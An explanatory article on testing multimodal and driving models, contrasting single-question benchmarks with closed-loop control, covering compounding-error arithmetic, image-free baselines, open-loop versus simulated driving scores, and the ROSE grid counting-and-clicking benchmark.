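# Testing multimodal language models on closed-loop control and on single-step perception

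## Answering about an image and acting in a loop: the two kinds of test

A multimodal language model, which many papers call a vision-language model or VLM, takes images as well as text. Its input can mix words and pictures in any order, and a video usually goes in as a series of still frames. Software cuts each picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes alongside the words. The model's output is text, which may be an answer ("the second drawer") or a command ("move the gripper 4 cm left") that another program carries out.

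Researchers can therefore test such a model in two ways. They can ask it one question about an image, or they can let it act, show it the result and let it act again until it finishes a task. Scores on the two kinds of test often differ. Some of the gap is arithmetic, and some comes from questions that a model can answer without looking at the image.

### One kitchen, two tests

The first kind of test is a static benchmark, a collection of separate questions with fixed inputs, in which no answer changes what the model sees next. For example, the model gets a photograph of a kitchen with four drawers and the question "Which drawer is open?" The tester compares the reply with an answer key, and the next question is about an unrelated picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a static benchmark of things that people infer from a scene at a glance. Each item is a tuple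 (m, q, g, R), and all four parts exist before the model runs. They are an image or video clip m, a question q, a reference answer g, and a set of criteria R that a reply has to meet in full.

In the second kind of test, the model controls a simulated robot arm in the same kitchen, and the instruction is "Put the cup in the open drawer." The model gets a camera picture and picks an action, the simulator carries it out, and a new picture comes back. This is a closed loop: each action changes the environment and so the next observation. One attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit, is an episode. Formally, an episode has these parts:

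- a hidden state $s_t$, which is where everything in the kitchen is at step $t$, including whatever the camera does not show;
- an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$, the camera picture;
- a history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ of pictures and actions so far;
- an action $a_t$, which the model chooses from the instruction and the history;
- a transition $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, the rule (possibly a random one) by which the action changes the kitchen;
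- a goal test $G(s)$, equal to 1 if the cup is in the open drawer and 0 otherwise;
- a step limit $L$.

The episode succeeds if $G(s_t) = 1$ at some step $t \le L$. Some tests are stricter and check the goal only where the model chooses to stop. *Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) studies a navigation task in which an agent follows written directions through a building and succeeds only if it stops within 3 metres of the right place.

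The model never receives $s_t$, and it may not receive all of $h_t$, depending on the harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its history and carries out its actions. *V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five video games, uses a deliberately simple harness. It sends the model about the last three screenshots, the rules of the game and the model's earlier reasoning, checks that the reply contains a valid action, and passes that action to the game. The same model may score differently in another harness, if only because the length of the history affects its choices.

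### What the loop adds

Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) drew an early contrast between the two kinds of test in *Embodied Question Answering*. They noted that in ordinary question answering about images, the model has no control over its view. Their test puts an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and asks, for example, what colour the car is. The car may be out of sight at the start, so the agent has to work out where a car might be, go there, and decide when it has seen enough to answer. To count the bedrooms, it would also have to remember which rooms it had already visited.

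Moving the cup is harder still. A model can correctly answer "the second drawer" without being able to point to the drawer's edge, but a gripper that closes two centimetres to the left of the cup will miss it. The model isn't told that it missed, so it has to see in the next picture that the cup is still on the counter, and then try something different. If anything in the scene moves by itself, the model must also act at the right moment, so latency, the time between an observation and the action chosen from it, begins to matter. Finally, the model has to recognise that it has finished, because if it carries on it may take the cup out again.

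Zheng and colleagues tested some of these abilities separately, on simplified game levels, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models. Most did far better than random play at judging positions and at grounding, which means linking a description to a definite place or object in the image. Almost none clearly beat random play at tracking a moving object. People scored 100 on both the first and fourth levels of a racing game. The best model score was 99.99 on the first level and 22.92 on the fourth, which requires reasoning over time. These models are long out of date, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do. But they show that a model can be much better at reading a single frame than at following changes across frames.

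### A hundred steps at 99%

A static benchmark reports accuracy averaged over independent questions, so a wrong answer to one does not affect the next. A closed-loop benchmark reports a success rate, the share of episodes in which the model reaches the goal, and the result of each episode depends on a whole sequence of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of measures for long text tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Step accuracy measures whether a single update is right, regardless of what came before it, while task accuracy measures whether the model has made no mistakes so far.

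Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that any error makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes 100 steps $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. At 95%, which would be a good score on many static benchmarks, it completes them about 0.6% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the length of task that a model completes with success rate $s$:

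$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, while a model with 99.9% accuracy can complete one of about 693 steps at the same success rate. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a chart of accuracies, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. A 50% success rate over 100 steps requires an accuracy of $0.5^{1/100}$ = 99.3% per step.

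If the model notices and undoes half of its errors before they do harm, the rate of fatal errors at 99% accuracy per step drops from 1% to 0.5%, and success over 100 steps rises to $0.995^{100}$ = 61%. Half may be too high. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, cites a 2025 comparison of three older models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own reasoning errors without outside feedback and the strongest model only 16.7%. At those rates, success over 100 steps would be 48% and 43%. But a camera supplies outside feedback, so a robot has a better chance of noticing that it dropped a cup than a model has of finding a mistake by rereading its own algebra.

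### Why real loops depart from the formula

Neither assumption holds in practice, and the departures go in both directions.

Success rates on long tasks can be higher than $p^t$ predicts because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model succeeds at 99.9% of steps on half the tasks in a benchmark and 98% on the other half. The average is 98.95%, from which the formula predicts 35% success over 100 steps. The actual rate is the mean of 90% and 13%, or about 52%. The failure rate per step also seems to fall as episodes go on, from 1.05% at the first step to 0.34% after a hundred. It is constant within every task, but by then most episodes on the hard tasks have already failed.

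This has caused confusion about how AI agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted data, mostly on software tasks, from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. A constant rate would give each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Ord warned in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the rate appear to decline. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had abandoned the constant rate because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found an apparent decline for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that a curve that seems to show a declining rate is equally compatible with rates that stay constant, or even rise, within each task.

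Error rates can also rise as a task goes on, and there is direct evidence of this. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the history, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect.

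Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models and found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each to discover the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. If accuracy per step stayed constant, doubling the length should square the success rate, giving 76% with 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

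The evidence for newer models is less direct. Zhao starts from the fact that if every task has its own constant failure rate, two runs at length $t$ both succeed exactly as often as one run at length $2t$. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, both runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests that failure rates rise within a task. This inference needs several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that human working time is a fair measure of difficulty. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

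All of this comes from text and software. In a visual loop, a wrong move can also lead the model to scenes unlike those it was trained on, where further errors are more likely. So the 37% is a reference point, and a real success rate may be well above or below it.

### The blind baseline

The arithmetic assumes that the per-step figure is accurate. A figure taken from a static benchmark may not be, because a high static score may overstate what the model perceives. The usual check is a blind baseline, which is the score of a model that gets the question, the instructions and the answer options, but no image. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of situated awareness, includes one to estimate how much the visual input contributes.

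Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, give two reasons why a model can do well without seeing the image. The wording may leave only one plausible answer, for example if a question about what is in the open drawer offers cutlery, a bicycle and snow. Or the question may ask for a fact that the model learned in training. They removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 well-known benchmarks because those questions could be answered from the text. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, their five test models averaged 66.7% without the diagrams.

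This problem appeared within a year in embodied question answering, the task with the car. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) describes a method that never enters the house. It finds the training question closest in wording and gives the most frequent answer to it, which scored 48.45%. The best navigating agent scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.32%, below the blind method, when it started 50 steps away. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and some answers were much more common than others. Sight did help an agent that reached the right place. With ideal navigation supplied, *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) reports 64.0% for the full model and 48.8% for the language-only version.

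Frontier models still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, and 48% without the images. The share of accuracy kept includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where a model with 75% accuracy would keep two-thirds of it by guessing at random. But random guessing would score only about 25% on questions with four options, so it does not explain GPT-5.1's 48%.

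GPT-5.1 did worse when the instructions said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when Asadi and colleagues left it out without saying so. Tests that announce the missing image therefore probably understate how well models can score without it. Asadi and colleagues also tried to fix the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter seems to keep questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, so the filtered score is also a poor measure of how well the model interprets images. Asadi and colleagues offer the filtered scores only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

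A static test can also be one that models do poorly on without the image. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where models write free answers instead of choosing from options, Guo and colleagues measured 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra with the image or video and 6.6% without it. The model scored well below people, who reached 93.1%, but nearly all of its score depended on seeing the image or video.

Testing a model in a loop doesn't guarantee that it uses the images, either. Hu and colleagues trained navigation agents with all visual features set to zero, and in unfamiliar buildings one of these agents reached the goal 31.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the same agent trained with visual features. The agents could move only between fixed points, and if the route offers a single left turn, an agent can follow "turn left at the couch" without detecting the couch. In *EmbodiedBench* (2025), a set of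 simulated household, navigation and manipulation tasks, removing the images lowered models' scores sharply on low-level control but much less on tasks with high-level actions. The simulator handles the reaching for a command like "put the cup in drawer 2", while a model that steers the gripper itself has to locate the cup.

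## Driving models: scores on recorded data and scores in simulation

Developers of self-driving cars encountered the difference between the two kinds of test long before anyone tried a language model as a driver. Because recordings of human driving are plentiful and an untested model in a real car is dangerous, they usually used open-loop evaluation, which scores a model's actions against recorded data without carrying them out. The model gets a recorded frame and predicts a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far the prediction is from what the human driver did. The next frame also comes from the recording, whatever the model predicted.

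A theoretical result from 2010 gave a reason to distrust such scores, and experiments from 2018 onwards showed that the distrust was justified.

### How one mistake leads to more

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the car observes. In imitation learning, researchers train a policy to copy an expert. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert met. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in this form:

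$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $J$ is the total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Until the learner makes a mistake, it sees what the expert would have seen, so the chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. After that the car may be somewhere the expert never was, say with two wheels on the verge, and the training data contains nothing about what to do there. In the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs $T$, one at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on:

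$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

A car that makes ten decisions a second and is wrong in 0.1% of recorded frames makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 10 seconds of recording (100 frames) and 0.2 in 20 seconds. If the same car drives itself and every decision after its first mistake is also wrong, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the mistakes. About 90% of the 10-second drives contain no mistakes, so the average of 4.9 comes entirely from the other 10%.

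This is a worst case, though some problems reach it. A car that drifts ten centimetres on a wide road can usually steer back if it has learned how. But good drivers rarely drift, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The researchers train a policy on the expert's recordings, let it drive, and collect the states it reaches. The expert then labels each of those states with the correct action. The researchers add the labelled states to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. The bound becomes

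$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

up to a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states collected from the learner's own drives. The new quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To see where the bound comes from, imagine that the expert takes the wheel for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the expert drives the whole way. Each change replaces one action, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and costs at most $u$, and there are $T$ changes. With $u = 5$ and the same 0.1%, the extra cost is 0.5 over 100 steps and 1.0 over 200.

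The guarantee holds only if an expert can label any state on request, the policy is retrained for enough rounds (roughly $uT$), and the policy can copy the expert well on all the collected states. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car off a bridge, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

A score on recorded data estimates $\varepsilon$ only in states the expert visited. Two policies with the same score can behave quite differently once they leave the expert's path.

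### Forty-five steering models

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, checked how much this matters in practice. They trained 45 neural networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, with anything from 12 minutes to 80 hours of training data. An automated expert handled the throttle and brake. On recorded data, they calculated six kinds of steering error:

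- squared error, the usual measure;
- absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight;
- absolute error weighted by speed;
- speed-weighted error accumulated over several steps;
- the share of frames in which the model confused left, straight and right;
- the share in which the error exceeded a set fraction of the correct angle.

Driving in the simulator was scored by the share of trips completed, the share of the distance covered, and the kilometres driven between infractions. Even among these measures, the correlation between the share of distance covered and kilometres between infractions was only 0.44.

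In a town and weather that the networks had not trained on, squared error had a correlation of 0.39 with the share of trips completed (omitting the minus sign, since lower error goes with better driving). The correlation was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for the left-straight-right measure. Weighting by speed did not raise the correlation further, although a mistake at high speed ought to matter more.

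Changing the test data helped more than changing the formula. With squared error, recordings in which the expert had to correct random disturbances gave a correlation of 0.54, and recordings that included two side cameras gave 0.77. A frame from a camera pointing 30 degrees to the left looks roughly like the view from a car that has turned off course. As in DAgger, the extra data covers places where the expert doesn't normally go.

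Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A badly timed turn takes up only a few frames, so it hardly affects the average error.

The correlations cover only the better half of the models by recorded score. Dropping the worst models usually weakens a correlation, so it may be stronger across all 45, but people mostly choose between good models. The improved formulas have not held up well. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports correlations with a broader driving score of 0.22 for the left-straight-right measure and 0.56 for the relative one. Its own measure, which accounts for the model's uncertainty, reached 0.69.

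### Planning a route without cameras

By 2023 many researchers were comparing planners on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. A planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and the main score is the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the one the human drove.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network that received no camera images. The network, which they called "an impractical toy", was given the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. The command reveals a little of the answer, because it comes from where the human driver went in the next three seconds, but even without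 it the error was only 0.35 m.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the test without the car's recent path, which a human driver had produced. They also measured how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road. All the planners below take the car's current speed as an input.

| Planner | Average error (m) | Hits another road user | Crosses road edge |
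|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose by only 9 cm. When Li and colleagues kept the images intact and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 m. One cause is that the cars drive straight in 73.9% of the data, so the current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds. The blank-image test is a driving version of the blind baseline and has the same limits. A planner can score well on nuScenes without seeing the road, but the last column shows that the cameras still help it stay on the road.

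Li and colleagues doubted that better nuScenes scores meant better planners. But *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) rejects the claim that open-loop evaluation is meaningless, and attributes its problems to the choice of test scenes and measures. The table partly supports that view, since one extra measure was enough to separate UniAD from the network without cameras.

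### When the ranking turns over

These nuScenes results cover only recorded data. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran the same planners on both kinds of test, using nuPlan, a benchmark with real recorded traffic and a simulator. According to their slides, *Predictive Driver Model* (2023), a learned planner called GC-PGP scored 82 on recorded data and 54 in simulation with traffic that reacts to the car. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of hand-written rules for keeping a safe distance, scored 38 on recorded data and 77 in simulation.

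*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, points out that the simulated cars follow a similar rule to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. Dauner and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the other cars repeated their recorded movements, so the shared rule couldn't help IDM, and it still won by 76 to 57.

Compounding error is probably only part of the explanation. An open-loop score rewards a planner for matching what one particular person did, so a planner that brakes a little earlier loses points even if it drives safely. Dauner and colleagues got their best open-loop results from a planner that used the centre line of its lane but no information about other cars, though ignoring other cars is unsafe. They concluded that predicting the human's path and driving well are "fundamentally misaligned" tasks. Their own planner used rules for the first part of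 the path and a learned correction for the rest, and it won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

### The case for recorded data

Open-loop tests on recorded data remain common because they are fast, repeatable and safe. Running a planner through CARLA takes hours, and the score can change by about 5 points between runs of the same model. Recorded tests also use real images and real traffic. As Li and colleagues point out, both are still hard to reproduce in simulation, so a closed-loop score may be a poor guide to how a model would drive on a real street. Simulation scores also depend on the rules of the test. Hydra-NeXt, a camera-based planner, scores 65.89 under one set of rules for slow driving and 73.86 under another.

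NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, tries to keep these advantages while coming closer to the loop. The planner proposes a four-second path from real camera images. The software then moves the car along that path among the recorded traffic and checks what would have happened. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

where $NC$ is avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, $DAC$ is staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ is keeping a safe time to any collision, $C$ is comfort and $EP$ is progress along the route. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a serious crash brings the score to zero, much as it would end a real drive. Distance from the human's path doesn't count.

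*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with scores on *Bench2Drive*, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA. The rank correlation for eight planners was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests. For seven planners measured by the older path errors, it was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected because lower error is better, but this one could easily be chance. UniAD had the lowest path error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score.

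With only eight planners, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differ in their sensors and training data as well as their design. The biggest discrepancy is for SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say is penalized as slow driving in closed-loop tests. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the Bench2Drive rules used for these scores report slow driving separately. In addition, two of the planners that overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had lower progress scores than it did on NAVSIM.

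Whatever the scoring formula, the recorded cars can't brake or swerve when the planner cuts in front of them, and four seconds is too short for small faults to build up. A slightly slow car loses almost nothing in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light and run out of time. Scores on recorded data seem safest for comparing versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which error on recorded data and failures in simulation both fell as models of one design grew, but the relationship did not hold across designs.

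### Language models at the wheel

Most of the planners discussed so far are not language models. Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about multimodal language models, whose open-loop test is often a set of questions about traffic scenes. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such models and found that they often gave plausible answers from general knowledge or hints in the text, even when the images were degraded or missing.

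Few results are still available for the same model on both recorded data and simulation. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. It lists a Bench2Drive driving score of 78.84 and a success rate of 57.73% for AutoVLA, but no open-loop score. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports results on both Bench2Drive and nuScenes, but uses stronger underlying models for nuScenes. *Language2Drive* (2026), which measures whether VLAs follow instructions, includes both kinds of test but defines success differently in each, so it reports the scores under separate names.

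The largest direct comparison is *DriveHierarchy* (2026). It tested 15 open models with 2 to 78 billion parameters on 14,000 questions and then had each model drive through 100 simulated scenarios. None is a frontier model of late 2026. The rank correlation between question scores and driving scores was 0.664 for questions about a single frame, 0.596 for questions that combine several views or moments, and 0.418 for questions about what happens next. With only 15 models, the last correlation could be due to chance. Gemma 3 27B drove best and came third on the questions. ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, came twelfth on the questions and fourth in driving.

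All of the models drove badly. Gemma scored 12.6, apparently out of 100, and nine of the 15 scored below 1.3. The score multiplies route completion, safety and efficiency, so half marks on all three would give only 12.5. Still, the correlations come mostly from models that can barely drive, and the order might differ among competent ones.

*Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids one weakness of questions about recorded data by testing models with questions during a simulated drive. A program with full access to the simulator works out the correct answers, even when the car has left the road, so the questions cover the states that the model itself reaches. For one question, the model chooses a direction and a speed from short lists, and ordinary control software carries out the choice. If the answer is unusable, the car follows its route at its current speed, so some of the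 driving score is due to the test harness rather than the model.

The test covered three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, in four set-ups each. Across these twelve combinations, the driving score has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the score on the question about what to do, and −0.78 with the score on the question about which objects in the scene matter. Much of the negative correlation comes from Gemma 3 4B, which named the objects best when it had to reason through a chain of questions, but then chose the wrong action. Its driving score with camera images was 15.0 with the chain and 37.5 without it. All the success rates are 0% or 20%, which suggests that each combination drove only a few routes, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Gemma's results do show that a correct description of the scene may not lead to a correct action.

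*DriveHierarchy* has the best evidence that the questions measure something useful for driving. It trained Qwen3-VL 8B on the kinds of question where the model was weakest, with no driving in the training data, and the model's driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0. Training only on questions about what other road users will do next raised the driving score to 4.6, about as much as training on single-frame questions did. Better perception can't explain that gain, because seven of the eight single-frame scores fell. Without a comparison model trained on unrelated questions, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from understanding traffic and how much from practice at giving answers in the required form.

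## ROSE: counting objects in a picture and clicking on them

Some of the driving models described a scene correctly and then chose the wrong action, but driving involves so much at once that the cause is hard to isolate. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests models in a much simpler setting, without a control loop. The model gets one picture and gives one answer, either a number or a list of places to click. If scores drop when the model has to click, part of the gap between seeing and acting exists before any action has changed the scene.

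### One grid, five tasks

Each picture is a grid in which most cells hold the same item and a few hold a slightly different one. The instructions name neither item, so the model has to work out which is the majority. Here is a small example with letters:

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | O | O | O | Q | O |
| Row 2 | O | O | O | O | O |
| Row 3 | O | Q | O | O | O |
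| Row 4 | O | O | O | O | Q |

The majority element is O. The exception set $E$ contains every cell that holds something else, so with the row number first, $E = \{(1,4), (3,2), (4,5)\}$. Each task also has a permitted region $R$, and the targets are the cells in both sets:

$$T = E \cap R$$

Every scene comes with five tasks:

- Count the odd items in the whole grid (3).
- Count them in a region, such as rows 3 to 4 (2).
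- Click on them in a region. For rows 3 to 4, the answer is (3,2) and (4,5).
- Click on them in an area highlighted in the picture. If the highlight covers rows 1 and 2, the answer is (1,4).
- Click on them everywhere outside a region, and give the number of clicks. If the region is row 4, the answer is (1,4) and (3,2), with a count of 2.

To click, the model writes coordinates as text, for example CLICK(R3,C2). It passes only if it lists every target and nothing else. Some regions, such as row 2, contain no targets. The correct count is then 0, and the correct click answer is the single word DONE.

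The benchmark has 1,512 scenes and 7,560 task instances, of which 5,560 form the test set. It uses easily confused Chinese characters, emoji and pixel art in place of letters. Wang and colleagues tested nine models, sent each task as a separate request, and disabled thinking modes where they could. The scores may therefore understate what the models can do when they reason before answering.

### Scores for counting and clicking

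A human annotator passed 98.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 92.2%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro passed 79.4%. The other seven models passed between 14.3% and 50.3%. The table gives pass rates in percent for the annotator and five of the models.

| | Count all | Count in region | Click in region | Click outside region | Click in highlighted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 97.7 |
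| GPT-5.5 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 84.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.8 | 93.9 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3 | 65.3 | 39.5 | 28.9 | 37.7 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64.2 | 56.9 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0 | 21.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 21.4 |

GLM-5V-Turbo's average score dropped the most, from 60.5% on the two counting tasks to 16.0% on the three clicking tasks. That is a drop of 44.5 points, compared with 37.5 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 23.4 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5.5.

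Some models scored much lower when they had to count in a region instead of the whole grid, even though neither task involved clicking. Qwen3-VL-Plus, an older model, fell from 66.4% to 30.6%. To count the odd items in rows 3 to 4, a model has to identify which row each one is in, so the region task tests location as well as recognition.

### What the controls rule out

Trouble making out the items in some pictures is not the main cause of the models' low clicking scores. When Wang and colleagues looked only at scenes where the same model had correctly counted all the odd items, Qwen3.6-Plus still averaged only 38.0% on the clicking tasks and GLM-5V-Turbo 17.8%, compared with 35.3% and 16.0% over all scenes. The small difference also means that a correct count is a weak predictor of correct clicking. The published averages imply that Qwen passed roughly 24% of the clicking tasks even in scenes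 that it had miscounted.

Another possibility is that models can locate the items but can't convert their positions into row and column numbers. To test this, Wang and colleagues had three models click on every odd item in the whole grid. Qwen scored 80.3% for counting, 67.1% for clicking on the whole grid, and 37.7% for clicking in a highlighted area. In the same order, Gemini scored 92.8%, 86.5% and 64.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 93.8%, 91.8% and 84.3%. All three models' scores fell more when the highlighted area was added than when the task changed from counting to clicking, so converting positions into coordinates explains only part of the drop.

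The main test uses different regions for counting and clicking, so the regions might also have differed in difficulty. In a matched version with the same picture and region for both tasks, Qwen counted correctly 63.2% of the time and clicked correctly 39.5% of the time. When Qwen counted correctly, it also clicked correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5.

Finally, a model could fail by writing its answer in the wrong form, since the scoring program rejects any extra words. This can't explain the results for Qwen3.6-Plus or GLM-5V-Turbo, which used a valid format more than 99% of the time. But only about 62% of the two Claude models' answers were valid, and invalid answers made up more than half of their failures on the clicking tasks, so their low scores are a poor measure of their visual perception.

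### When the right answer is to click on nothing

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is applying the current region to what the model has seen, but their breakdown suggests a narrower explanation for the two strongest models.

Judging from the published averages, about three in ten clicking tasks have no target. Gemini passed 32.9% of these and 86.0% of the others, which is almost the same as its 86.5% for clicking in the whole grid, where there is always a target. Nearly all of its drop from that score therefore comes from tasks where it should have clicked on nothing. The gap is smaller for GPT-5.5, which passed 85.1% of the tasks without a target and 92.3% of the others.

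Qwen has a wider problem with regions. It passed 11.3% of the tasks without a target and 44.1% of those with one, the latter below its 67.1% for the whole grid. When the permitted region covered between half and three-quarters of the grid, Qwen gave the answer for the whole grid 59.3% of the time.

The prompt may cause some of these failures. Both of its example click answers contain cells to click on, and it never shows DONE by itself, so a model that finds no targets might not realise that it can give an empty answer. But formatting can explain at most about half of Gemini's failures on these tasks, because only 6.6% of all its answers were invalid. It explains almost none of Qwen's. Even after correctly counting zero odd items in a region, Qwen failed the matching click task 81.7% of the time, nearly always by wrongly listing cells.

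### How much a correct count proves

A count can be right because two mistakes cancel out. If a model misses one Q in the example grid and mistakes an O for a Q, it still answers 3. When Qwen clicked on objects in the whole grid, it made the right number of clicks 86.0% of the time, but in 22% of those cases at least one click was in the wrong place. *JRDB-AVR* (2026), which tests reasoning about people in real scenes, found a similar problem. Its best baseline score was 33.65 for answers but only 13.01 for identifying the evidence behind them, such as the right person at the right moment.

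Clicking also requires more precision, because every coordinate has to be right. If a model places each item correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it places all three items in a set correctly only 73% of the time. Larger grids made clicking harder. Qwen's clicking score fell from 42.8% on the smallest grids to 22.7% on the largest, while its counting score barely changed. If independent misplacements were the main problem, clicking scores should also have fallen steadily as the number of targets rose, but they did not.

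The human score is not directly comparable either. It comes from one trained annotator, who could zoom in and who selected cells on a web page instead of writing their coordinates. The score shows that the tasks are solvable, but not how accurately people would do them in the models' format.

ROSE does show a gap between counting objects and clicking on them, even without closed-loop control, but the gap reflects a mix of imprecise location, confusion about regions and a tendency to avoid empty answers. GPT-5.5 nearly closes the gap, so it isn't an unavoidable result of answering with coordinates.

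### Reading a dial and turning it

With a loop, the gap can even reverse. *VISTA* (Jia, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a paper about choosing camera angles, tested models on simulated household appliances. An air fryer, for example, has a timer knob with settings from "off" to 60 minutes. In one task the model reads the current setting from a picture, and in another it judges whether the knob has reached a given goal. In the closed-loop task, the model chooses "increase", "decrease" or "stop". After each "increase" or "decrease", the simulator turns the knob by one setting and returns a new picture. The model succeeds if it stops at the goal within 10 steps.

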